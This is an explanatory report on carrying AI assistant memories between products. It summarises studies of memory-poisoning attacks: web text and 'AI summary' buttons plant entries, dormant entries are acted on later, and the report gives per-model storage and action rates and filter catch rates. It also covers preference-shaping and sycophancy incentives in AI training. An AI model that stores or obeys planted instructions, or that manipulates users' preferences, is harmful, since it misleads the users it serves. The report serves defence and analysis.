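*HaluMem* (2025) uses the term "memory hallucination" for information that a memory system invents, gets wrong, contradicts or leaves out when it creates or updates entries. To study the later effects of such mistakes, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, traced wrong answers to questions about very long conversations back to the earliest step that had failed. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the system should have declined to give one, 97.7% of errors began with an unsupported or overgeneralised claim being written to memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, most errors (63.8%) came from retrieval.

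A false entry can make a question look answerable when it isn't. In an example from the paper, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores a general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and omits the warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. A new assistant receives only the claim, without the conversation showing that it rests on one friend's experience.

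An error can also lead to new ones after the move. Dash and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's existing entries influence the ones it saves later. If Maya's new assistant imports "Prefers aisle seats", it might later record that she values comfort on flights, and then that she would pay for extra legroom. Both entries would look like fresh observations because of their recent dates, although they are based on the same two bookings.

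### Text planted by outsiders

Agents read web pages, emails and files that anyone may have written, and some of that text contains instructions aimed at the agent. An agent with memory may save these instructions as the user's own preference and follow them for months, instead of only while the text is in its context window.

Companies already try to plant entries in assistants' memories as a form of advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Typically, a button offered an AI summary of a page but also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for planting such entries are freely available. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded,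 but notes that results varied between assistants and over time.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether planted entries can lie dormant. They hid a false memory about the user in ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, and later started a new conversation without the document. The attack works only if the assistant stores the entry, retrieves it later and acts on it. These are the results for four models that manage their own memory:

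| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction about actions | Acted on the instruction in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The last column leaves out attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations on a related topic and in 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. On unrelated topics, it never succeeded more than 5% of the time. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of the 25 worked on each, but they had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

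A dormant entry is hard to notice because it rarely affects answers on unrelated topics. If Maya tests her new assistant with 20 travel requests, she won't discover a planted entry about which bank to recommend.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false instructions, but it acted on them 60% of the time when they were already in its memory. It was therefore much better at keeping them out of memory than at ignoring them once stored, and an import could bypass that first defense. If ChatGPT stores a planted entry and Maya pastes her list into Claude, the entry reaches Claude in a message from its own user, with no sign that it came from a website. None of these studies moved a poisoned profile between rival products, so nobody knows how often an import tool would catch such an entry.

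An agent's vulnerability to planted entries also depends on the product around the model. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, attacked two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, that ran the same model. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it runs a search. Planted content entered HERMES's memory in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw's in 34.3%. Once there, it influenced 64.7% of follow-up requests to HERMES and 17.4% of those to OpenClaw. An entry that had little effect in Maya's old assistant might therefore have more in one that reads her whole profile every time.

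Planted text can also spread to other entries in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one piece of text during an agent's first task and following it through later ones, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, and text refined for each system influenced at least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs. In one system, A-MEM, planted material came up again in most later sessions, and in 63% of those sessions at least some of it came from entries the agent had written or changed after the attack. Deleting the original entry would have left these copies in place.

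Planted text has less influence when the memory already holds a lot of harmless material. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and none with Letta. The systems had many other entries to retrieve. A short imported list has far fewer, so one planted entry among Maya's four could easily be retrieved whenever she books a trip.

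### Preferences the assistant has shaped

A true entry can still be a problem if the old assistant helped create the preference it records. If Maya's assistant showed her only fares near $600, she may have grown used to them and come to distrust cheap tickets. "Will pay up to $600" would then describe her correctly.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that common training methods can reward this kind of influence. They take the standard mathematical model of a decision-making agent and let the person's preferences change. Let θₜ be the person's state of mind at time *t*, which determines how she scores the system's action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. A recommender system that learns from clicks as they happen is, in effect, maximising

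Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ | θₜ)

The person rates each moment by the preferences she has at that moment, so the system can gain by making her easier to please. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him, although the original Bob would have objected.

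Scoring everything by the person's original preferences, θ₀, does not always remove the incentive. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, steering him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Their examples are deliberately simple and show what a perfect optimiser would do, not what any product has done. They argue that training language models on human ratings resembles scoring a whole interaction by the person's final state of mind, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model could then raise its score by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. They suggest this may help explain the sycophancy and deception that other researchers have described. A model that learns to please raters does not necessarily change what users want over months of use. To show such a change,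 researchers would need to measure users' preferences before and after that period and compare them with those of people who had not used the assistant.

The profile describes Maya as she is on the day she leaves her old assistant, so the preferences she has at that point become the new assistant's θ₀. If the new assistant serves those preferences faithfully, it locks in whatever influence the old one had on them. One real entry in Dash and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A new assistant might mistake that dependence for the way the user likes to make medical decisions.

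Someone has to decide which version of a person's preferences to carry forward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Four of them, loosely adapted to Maya's fares, illustrate these problems.

| Preferences to carry forward | What the new assistant would do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her current ones | Offer fares up to $600 | Accepts whatever the old assistant encouraged |
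| The ones she had before the old assistant | Go by her earlier bookings | Ignores changes she has good reasons for |
| The ones she would have developed without it | Estimate them | Nobody can observe them, and they exclude anything useful the assistant taught her |
| Whatever every version of her would accept | Act only where they all agree | May leave it nothing to do |

The last answer has a precise form. Let *EU*(π | θ) be the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect to give policy π, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. The system may use π only if

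*EU*(π | θ) ≥ *EU*(π₀ | θ) for every θ

In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Still, Carroll and colleagues point out that people can usually help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Maya's new assistant could show her the $390 fares next to the $590 ones. Her choices would then be better evidence than the old entry, and nobody would have to decide which version of her is the real one.

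### Why a signature doesn't make an entry true

A digital signature on Maya's profile shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If a planted entry was already in the old assistant's memory when the assistant exported it, the signature covers that entry too, and may even make it look more trustworthy. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, express the point as

Authenticated(*v*) ⇏ True(φ(*v*))

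where *v* is an entry and φ(*v*) is the claim it contains. Even a message that Maya signed herself establishes only that she made the claim. She may have been mistaken, or have changed her mind since.

Signatures can still help the new assistant find every entry from a source it later learns was compromised, but they don't help with a shaped preference or an honest mistake.

### Typed provenance

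He and Yu propose to record what kind of evidence each entry is, as well as where it came from. An entry might be an observed event, a report by a named person, an interpretation or a model's guess. The system can derive new entries from old ones, but it can never turn a guess into an observation, however many times it rewrites the text. Two entries *u* and *v* count as independent evidence only if both have recognised original sources and share none of them:

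*R*ᵤ ≠ ∅, *R*ᵥ ≠ ∅ and *R*ᵤ ∩ *R*ᵥ = ∅

Here *R*ᵤ is the set of original sources behind *u*. Maya's entries about aisle seats, comfort and legroom all come from the same two bookings, so they would not count as independent support for each other. The rule also defeats an attacker who repeats one false claim on several websites, provided the system can trace the copies to a common origin. If Maya withdraws a source, perhaps because one booking was for a colleague, the system withdraws every entry that has no other adequate support.

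He and Yu tested the scheme on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the assistant was about to make a statement about the user or itself that needed qualification. The typed system let none of these through unqualified and preserved all five legitimate statements. A simpler system that only tagged each entry with its source let 18 of the 19 through unqualified. But the cases came as structured data, so the test didn't require a language model to read a conversation and choose the labels. If Maya's old assistant mistakes a sentence on a web page for something she typed, it will label the sentence as her own report, and every later check will rely on that wrong label.

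Ha and colleagues sort entries by function instead, keeping facts, events and rules in separate stores. Their system scored 89.5% on HaluMem's measure of resistance to false memories, which they report as a 28.27% improvement. Separating entries this way addresses errors like the ibuprofen one, in which a single event becomes a general fact. It wouldn't stop a planted preference, because the system would store it with the genuine ones.

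### Filters and warnings

Another defence is to tell the model that outside text is data and not instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around each outside document and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then stored none of the false preferences and beliefs, and GPT-5.5 stored 4.6%. GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%, and 84.0% when the attack was adapted to the defence. An optimised warning without markers cut the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. Models given the warning still saved what users directly asked them to save.

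This defence is awkward to apply to an import, because Maya's list mixes her own words with text from elsewhere. If the new assistant treated the whole list as data, "Keep answers short" would stop working as an instruction. It could instead treat imported entries as descriptions of her, so that "Prefers aisle seats" could affect how it ranks flights, but no entry could authorise it to spend money, send files or skip a security check. None of these studies tested such a rule.

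Companies can also scan for planted text. Dash, Ge and colleagues tried four existing filters designed to catch instructions hidden in outside content:

| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text | Caught when the attack looked like ordinary information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 18.3% |
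| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 10.7% |

Retraining or adapting the filters helped only a little. PIGuard rose to 47.7% with 5.3% false alarms, and PromptArmor got slightly worse.

Suppose Maya imports 200 entries, two of them planted, and PromptArmor works as well on entries as it did in this test. It would wrongly flag about two harmless entries, which she could check in a minute. But if its misses are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one planted entry gets through (1 − 0.677² ≈ 0.54), or 82% if both look like ordinary information. With DataFilter, she would also have more than 100 harmless entries to check.

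Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a scanner that searches a whole document for planted text before the assistant reads it. The best version scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the text. After a transfer, however, the new assistant has only one short sentence about the user and can't search the original document for the suspicious wording that surrounded it.

### Quarantine and review by the user

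A new assistant could quarantine imported entries, storing them but not acting on them until something confirms them. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* lists quarantine, merging and rejection among the options for any proposed change to memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues recommend quarantine for entries from untrusted sources. Neither paper measures how well it works.

Quarantine's main drawback is delay. If the assistant quarantined everything, it might book Maya a 7 a.m. flight in February while her 9 a.m. rule was still waiting for approval. A more selective version would apply restrictions at once and hold permissions for approval. The 9 a.m. rule would take effect immediately, while the $600 limit and any claim that a company is trustworthy would wait for her answer. A false restriction usually does less harm than a false permission, perhaps causing her to miss a bargain,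 but a company could still plant an instruction never to use its competitor.

Most of these defences eventually depend on the user. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's memory and delete anything they don't remember creating, but gives no figures on how well people do this. Maya is the best judge of a mistaken inference, because she knows whether she likes aisle seats. A planted entry is harder to recognise, especially in a long list without the original messages. "Trusts this site for travel advice" looks like something she might once have said. Maya should begin with entries that name a company or grant a permission, because Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial manipulation among the easiest goals to plant.

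User review is least likely to catch a preference that the assistant has shaped. If the assistant has led Maya to distrust cheap tickets, she will read "Will pay up to $600" and approve it because she agrees with it.

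## Stores that users hold and agents query

Every import described so far gives the new assistant its own copy of Maya's profile. If she recovers early from surgery, or finds that a website planted one of the entries, she has to correct each copy separately and remember which assistants have one. The alternative is to keep a single record in a store she controls, perhaps started from a bundle or an old export. Agents request only what a task needs, and once she corrects an entry, the next agent to request it gets the corrected version.

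A store stays current, whereas a copy of the user's preferences and memories goes out of date. However, every agent that uses the store depends on it to be online, find the right entries and withhold the rest. A copy keeps working even if the company that made it closes.

### The Human Context Protocol

Shah, South and colleagues propose such a store in *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. At present, they argue, each provider infers preferences from behaviour and keeps the result in its own systems, where users have little control over it. Language models can instead work from preferences that people state in their own words, so the Human Context Protocol (HCP) stores preferences in natural language. Agents must authenticate themselves, each can access only part of the record, and the user can revoke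 that access.

An HCP server sits between an assistant such as ChatGPT and the program that manages the user's memories, which could be a plain conversation log or a specialised system such as A-MEM. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*, the server doesn't depend on how the assistant or the memory program works internally. It gives the assistant three tools, one to describe how the store organises preferences, one to search them, and one to update them.

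The ICML paper comes with a working prototype, and Stanford and Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* lists an open-source demonstration. The lab still aims to create a reference implementation that other developers would copy or test against. Tobin South, a co-author of the paper, also works at Anthropic on agents and on the protocol that assistants would most likely use to reach an HCP server, according to South's Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile.

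### One request, from question to log entry

According to the workshop report from Stanford HAI, such a store needs an authorisation service to check who is asking, a "context router" to select what to disclose, and a log of every access. In the invented example below, Maya asks her new assistant on 3 February to book a flight to Lisbon for the 12th. The steps follow the report's design and HCP's three tools.

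1. The assistant asks for permission to read Maya's flight preferences for one week, to book one trip. Maya signs in to her store and approves. The store issues a token, a code that the assistant must send with each request.
2. The assistant asks how the store is organised. It learns that entries have a category, a source, a date and a confidence level.
3. It searches for preferences that apply to a flight to Lisbon on 12 February.
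4. The authorisation service confirms that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, that Maya hasn't revoked it and that its scope covers flights.
5. The router selects the relevant entries and removes any details the assistant doesn't need.
6. The store sends the answer and adds a line to the log.

| Entry in the store | What the assistant receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No flights before 9 a.m. until March; recovering from surgery | "No departures before 9 a.m. Firm. Stated by the user." | The trip is in February, so the assistant needs neither the end date nor the surgery |
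| Prefers aisle seats | "Prefers aisle seats. Inferred, not confirmed." | Relevant, but a guess |
| Will pay up to $600 | Nothing | The assistant can search for fares without it |
| Keep answers short | Nothing | Outside the token's scope |

The log line might look like this: "3 February, 10.14. New assistant. Purpose: flight booking. Two entries read, health details withheld." The log is append-only, so programs can add lines but can't change old ones. If the assistant then books a 7 a.m. flight, Maya can see that it received the 9 a.m. rule and ignored it. After an ordinary import, she would have to work out whether the assistant had received the rule at all.

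If the assistant asks again about a flight in April, the store applies the end date itself and returns only the seat preference. Maya gets a booking that suits her recovery without telling another company about the surgery, which would be hard with a copied list. But she loses some flexibility, because an assistant that doesn't know the reason has to ask her about an 8.50 flight.

The assistant uses the third tool after the trip, if it has noticed something worth keeping. In Stanford HAI's design, a new observation enters the store as a candidate, along with its source, so that Maya can inspect and correct it.

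#### Where the request can go wrong

An agent can miss a relevant entry because of how the store categorizes it. Maya's 9 a.m. rule concerns both flights and health. If the store files it only under health, an assistant with a token for flights won't retrieve it and may book the 7 a.m. flight.

The risk is greater in medicine. Stanford HAI gives the example of Ethan, a child whose family moves to another state. His parent lets the new clinic read only his vaccination record. That protects his privacy, but if the store lists a severe reaction to an earlier dose under allergies, the clinic won't see it. The workshop left open whether permissions should be set by subject, purpose, role or single session. Shah and colleagues also discuss high-stakes uses and whether companies have enough incentive to adopt the protocol.

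A router that uses a language model will also make mistakes. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) objects to letting such a model decide what to disclose, because its output is probabilistic, so nobody can rule out a leak. A router that leaked private data in 1% of requests would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Stanford HAI suggests combining small models with fixed rules. A fixed rule can guarantee that a flight token never opens the medical file, but deciding which of Maya's flight preferences matter for Lisbon still takes judgement.

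The log creates a privacy problem of its own, because it shows which agents Maya uses, when, and for what. Whoever runs the store could learn a good deal from it without reading any of her preferences. She could avoid this by running the store on her own device, but she would then have to maintain it.

### What the Model Context Protocol supplies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released on 25 November 2024, gives assistants a common way to connect to a store. A developer puts an MCP server in front of a data source, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it without custom software. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes three things a server can offer: resources, such as files or database records; tools, which are functions the assistant can run; and prompts, which are reusable templates. HCP's search and update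 functions would fit naturally as tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gained authorisation rules in March 2025, according to AI Engineer's history, *Model Context Protocol*. The rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets someone give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over the password. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 large technology and AI companies in October 2025 and found that 16 used MCP in their own products. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* describes a home-made store that links a code repository, Google Docs and Notion to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini through a single MCP connection.

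MCP doesn't define a shared meaning for the data it carries. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it as covering communication and syntax while intentionally leaving semantics largely unspecified. One store might return "seat: aisle, 0.7" and another "Maya usually likes the aisle", and both would be valid replies. Similarly, a permission scope named "travel" could cover only flights in one store and include hotel bills in another. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) noted that memory servers had no standard set of tools, fields, scopes or consent terms.

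According to an O'Reilly article, MCP also gives agents access only to what a service chooses to expose. If Maya's old provider offered her saved entries through MCP but not its background inferences, her new assistant could not request the inferences.

HCP would fill part of this gap by standardising how an assistant searches and updates preferences, and by letting it look up how a particular store organises them. But each model would still interpret the preferences itself, so two assistants could disagree about the $40 aisle seat, as they could with identical bundles.

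### Solid, me.md and Puda

Three other projects give the user control of the record. They differ in where they store it and how they stop an agent from reading too much.

| Project | Where the record is | What an agent gets | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | An online "pod" that the user controls | The specific data she allows an application to read | Usable, with limited adoption |
| me.md | Plain text files on the user's machine | Files that apply to the task | Experimental draft |
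| Puda | A server under the user's control, filled by a browser extension | One of three levels of detail | Research system |

Solid is the oldest of the three and began with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. It lets users hold their own data, instead of each company keeping its own data about them. Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025) describes applications as interchangeable views of data that the user owns, so Maya could change travel apps without moving her travel history. Stanford HAI attributes Solid's slow progress to the difficulty of hosting one's own data store (a pod), an immature set of applications, and poor support for permissions in ordinary language. Some people are still building on Solid, including a developer who writes in *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid* that people who move between countries or jobs lose their context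 each time, and that Solid could let them keep it.

The draft *me.md* avoids hosting. Maya would write preferences such as "No flights before 9 a.m. until March" in a file and tell an agent to read it. The agent can propose additions, but they become memory only if she agrees, and her refusals stay in effect. This would stop a web page from adding an entry without her knowledge, although she could still approve a bad one. The draft also states that "Knowledge of your preferences is not permission to act for you."

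me.md has weak enforcement because it has no server to check a token. An agent that can open the folder can probably read all of it, and only the software running the agent can limit it to the files for one task. Stanford HAI's design, by contrast, is meant to keep a store trustworthy without relying on other programs to comply voluntarily. me.md is also a tiny project, with one star on GitHub.

Puda comes from researchers at SoftBank and several smaller Japanese organisations. Its browser extension records the pages a user visits, and a small model summarises each page and extracts keywords. The user then chooses whether an agent gets detailed history, keywords, or only categories from a fixed list. The list has 26 broad categories, 256 narrower ones and 810 at the finest level. If the user shares only categories, the system can't accidentally reveal a hospital's name, because it can output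 only what is on the list.

Maeda and colleagues tested the three levels on a travel-planning agent. When given categories instead of detailed browsing history, the agent scored 97.2% as high, as judged by another language model. That may overstate how much of the history's benefit the categories preserve, because the agent also received a basic profile at every level. If it had scored 90 with only that profile and 100 with the detailed history, a score of 97.2 would preserve 72% of the benefit.

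A fixed list also can't express anything its designers left out. It might include "air travel" but wouldn't include "nothing before 9 a.m. until March", so categories suit recommendations better than firm limits. The system in the experiment sent browsing summaries to a cloud model, GPT-5 nano, to choose the categories, so not all the data stayed with the user. Maeda and colleagues designed an authorisation system based on OAuth but didn't build it, so they tested the value of coarse data but not whether scopes or revocation work.

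### Earlier standards for preferences

Engineers have tried to standardise people's preferences before, and those attempts ran into several of the problems that HCP would face.

#### Privacy preferences: P3P and APPEL

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. P3P let websites publish their data practices, including what they collected, why, and who received it, in a form that browsers could read and compare with the user's preferences. A companion language, APPEL, let people write those preferences as rules and share them, so a consumer group could have published a rule set for its members to import. Each rule ended in an action, such as sending the browser's request, limiting the data sent with it, or blocking it.

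APPEL never got beyond a draft. Its rules matched patterns in a site's policy, and it was easy to write a rule that did something its author hadn't intended. P3P reached browsers, most importantly Internet Explorer 6, which used a shortened version to decide whether to accept cookies. Some sites responded by sending whatever codes the browser would accept, whether or not they were true. W3C eventually declared the standard obsolete. Kochar and colleagues attribute P3P's low adoption to the lack of enforcement, and give the same reason for the failure of its successor, Do Not Track, which relied on companies to regulate themselves.

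The next attempt, Global Privacy Control, has done better with a far smaller vocabulary. It sends one signal, which tells a site not to sell or share the user's data. California's privacy law gives the signal legal force, and its regulations require every browser to include it from 2027. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions, and Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly. The comparison suggests that Maya's store could label every answer "use only for this booking", but that the label would have little effect unless somebody could penalise companies for ignoring it.

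#### Accessibility settings: ISO/IEC 24751 and GPII

ISO/IEC 24751, a 2008 standard for education, covers needs more than tastes. One part describes a learner's requirements, such as captions or large text, and another describes learning materials in matching terms, so a system can pick the captioned version of a lesson for a learner who needs it.

The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure (GPII) extended the idea to devices. Someone with low vision would save her preferences once, identify herself at a library computer, and have its text size and contrast change automatically. GPII had to translate the preferences because each product has its own settings. Converting directly between every pair of ten products would take 90 one-way converters, while a shared vocabulary would take 20, one into it and one out of it for each product.

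European and American research projects built working versions, and some of the work continued in Morphic, a free program that makes accessibility settings easier to find and carry between computers. GPII didn't become the universal service its founders had hoped for. A likely reason is that every converter has to be updated whenever a product changes, while research grants run out. Still, the approach worked for individual settings because their meaning is concrete. A user can see at once whether the text is large enough. Unlike "prefers aisle seats," Maya's 9 a.m. limit is also concrete, since anyone can check a departure time.

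#### User-model ontologies

An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. In 2005, researchers in Saarbrücken introduced the General User Model Ontology (GUMO) so that different programs could exchange information about the same person. A statement could record what a user preferred and how strongly. The accompanying format had fields for the statement's creator, evidence, confidence, duration and permitted purpose, which is nearly everything Maya's four-entry table needed.

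GUMO's use stayed mostly within research, probably because few companies with large products wanted to exchange such statements, and because fitting each program's own model of its users to a general one took effort. Its limited use evidently wasn't due to missing fields for provenance or expiry, since it had both.

HCP doesn't need a complete ontology, because language models can read preferences that nobody has classified. This avoids much of the work that hindered GUMO, but it makes misinterpretations harder to detect. Developers could combine the two approaches, using exact fields for firm limits and the user's own words for everything else.

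### What revocation can't undo

When Maya revokes a token, the store refuses the assistant's next request. The assistant keeps what it has already received. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the answers it got before that point, it may still have

*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ

together with anything it inferred from them. Revocation stops this collection from growing but doesn't make it smaller.

The assistant could easily save the store's answers in its own memory. ChatGPT saved most of its memory entries unprompted, so an assistant might well save "No departures before 9 a.m.", without its end date, after reading it in the store. In April, the store would correctly return no limit on departure times, but the assistant could keep avoiding early flights because of its copy. To prevent this, the assistant would have to leave the store's answers out of its memory or check each one against the store before reusing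 it.

The information may also have gone further. In a travel example from Kochar and colleagues, the user's assistant gives a name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. Users typically know only the first agent in such a chain. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives a similar example: an agent renewing a driving licence might need someone's calendar, medical records and bank statements, and would hold that data as it moved between apps. Stanford HAI's workshop listed as an open question how withdrawing consent should take effect across connected tools. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show how privacy preferences can accompany data through MCP and between agents. A deletion request could follow the same route, but each company along it would still have to comply.

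Disclosing less in the first place is more reliable. The store could withhold the 9 a.m. rule and answer only whether a particular flight is acceptable. Even then, an agent could work out the rule from enough answers. If there are 37 departures, one every ten minutes from 6 a.m. to noon, an agent can find Maya's limit with at most six yes-or-no questions by halving the remaining range each time. A store would therefore need to limit both the number and the subjects of the questions an agent may ask.

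Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can keep collecting data from the store. After revoking a token, Maya should also open the assistant's memory page and delete whatever the assistant saved from her store. She can't do the same with the hotel's agent if she doesn't know it received anything.

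## Giving preferences to an agent with opposing interests

Maya's store didn't give her own assistant the $600 entry, because the assistant could search for fares without it. The entry would be much more useful to an airline's sales agent. The main objection to it so far has been that it is a guess, but suppose the guess is right and $600 is the most Maya would pay for her flight. If the airline reads the entry, she will pay more because it is accurate.

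### What the airline does with her limit

Say that each extra passenger costs the airline $300. A quarter of its buyers, Maya among them, would pay up to $600, and the rest up to $400. An airline that can't tell them apart has to choose one fare for everyone:

| Fare | Who buys | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Everyone | $100 |
| $600 | One in four | $300 ÷ 4 = $75 |

Suppose Maya's profile says she would pay up to $600 for a flight. A sales agent that can't read the profile charges her $400, which leaves her $200 better off than if the agent had read it and charged her full limit. She gets the flight she asked for in either case, so the higher fare doesn't look like a mistake.

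The same information could help a different buyer. If *q* is the share of buyers with a $600 limit, a $600 fare earns the airline an average of $300*q* per buyer, which is more than $100 when *q* is above one-third. A buyer with a $400 limit then can't fly unless the airline learns his limit from his profile and sells him a seat for less. Some buyers therefore have good reason to share their limits, and their choices affect Maya.

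### Why silence may not protect her

A right to keep her profile private protects Maya only while enough of the $400 buyers stay silent too. They already pay the most they are willing to, so even a small discount will tempt them to disclose. Suppose the airline takes $10 off for anyone who proves a limit of $400. All the $400 buyers do so and pay $390. Only the $600 buyers are still silent, so the airline charges silent buyers $600, and Maya pays $200 more although she has disclosed nothing.

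The discount raises the airline's average profit from $100 to ¾ × $90 + ¼ × $300 = $142.50. It works even if many of the $400 buyers ignore it, because the airline will raise the fare for silent buyers once more than a third of them have a $600 limit. That happens when just over a third of the $400 buyers have taken the discount.

Economists call this process unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981. Suppose an insurer charges travellers what it expects their claims to cost, and four equally common types of traveller cost $20, $40, $60 and $80. If nobody shares medical records, everyone pays the average, $50. The $20 and $40 travellers then send in their records to get a lower price. The average for the rest is now $70, so the $60 travellers send theirs too. Only the $80 travellers still withhold their records, so if Maya is one of them because of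 her surgery, the insurer can work that out from her silence.

The argument assumes that people can prove what they disclose without spending money or effort, and that the insurer knows everyone has records and draws the right conclusion when someone withholds them. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) cites earlier work showing that markets may not unravel if disclosure takes money or effort, if the other side is naive, or if it can't tell whether a silent person has any evidence. That last uncertainty protects many users of AI assistants today. More than a third of the people who donated their ChatGPT data to Garimella's audit had no saved memories, so an airline could learn little from a missing profile. If every assistant could easily export a signed profile, withholding one would reveal more. But a signature doesn't make an entry true, so an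 airline would probably want evidence such as past purchases before giving a discount.

Unravelling can also fail because a buyer gains nothing by revealing a low limit. In the model Ali and colleagues study, a seller can't promise a discount in advance, so it would charge a buyer who proved a limit of $400 exactly $400. They show that if buyers can reveal only everything or nothing to a single seller, no buyer ends up better off than when everyone pays the same price, and some outcomes leave all of them worse off.

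Buyers can do better if they can prove that their limit falls within a range. Suppose limits are spread evenly between $0 and $800 and a seat costs the seller nothing, so its best single price is $400. Buyers with limits above $400 prove only that they are in the top half, and still pay $400. Those with limits between $200 and $400 prove that range and pay $200, and so on. Charging any group more than the bottom of its range would lose the seller too many sales to be worthwhile. Nobody pays more than before, and people with limits under $400 can now buy. Averaged over all buyers, the value they keep rises from $100 to $133. But the same market could also settle on full disclosure, with the seller charging each buyer their full limit, so somebody would have to coordinate the ranges.

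Competition makes even all-or-nothing disclosure useful. In another example from the paper, a customer who strongly prefers one of two firms reveals this only to the other firm. That firm cuts its price to win her over, and her favourite then has to charge half what it otherwise would. If scopes could differ by recipient, Maya could do the same with two airlines.

### Claims that nobody can check

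Maya's agent could instead tell the airline, without proof, that she can't go above $400. Any other $600 buyer's agent could make the same claim, so a sensible airline would ignore it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed messages like this, which economists call cheap talk. They cost nothing to send, and the other side can't verify them.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. If aisle and middle seats cost the same, Maya has no reason to lie about which she prefers, and the airline has no reason to doubt her. When interests only partly agree, vague claims can work where exact ones can't. Suppose travellers need an amount of legroom θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The airline wants to give each of them θ, but each wants a little more, θ + *b*. If the airline believed exact numbers, everyone would exaggerate. It can still make sense of two messages, "a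 little" for needs below some point *a* and "a lot" for needs above it. The average needs in the two groups are *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2, so the airline provides those amounts. Someone exactly at *a* must like both equally, which means that her ideal amount lies halfway between them:

*a* + *b* = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], so *a* = ½ − 2*b*

If *b* is 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. If *b* is 0.25 or more, there is no dividing point, and the words carry no information. The more people's interests diverge, the less they can credibly communicate, and Maya and the airline want opposite things on price.

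### Agents that bargain and shop

The theory describes people who reason perfectly, but experiments have started to show what AI agents do in the same position. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, each employee first told Claude what to buy or sell, at what prices and in what style, and these answers became the agent's instructions. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

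Anthropic ran four versions of the market, two with only Claude Opus and two that mixed Opus with the weaker Claude Haiku. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. A user can therefore lose money to a better negotiator even if her profile stays private.

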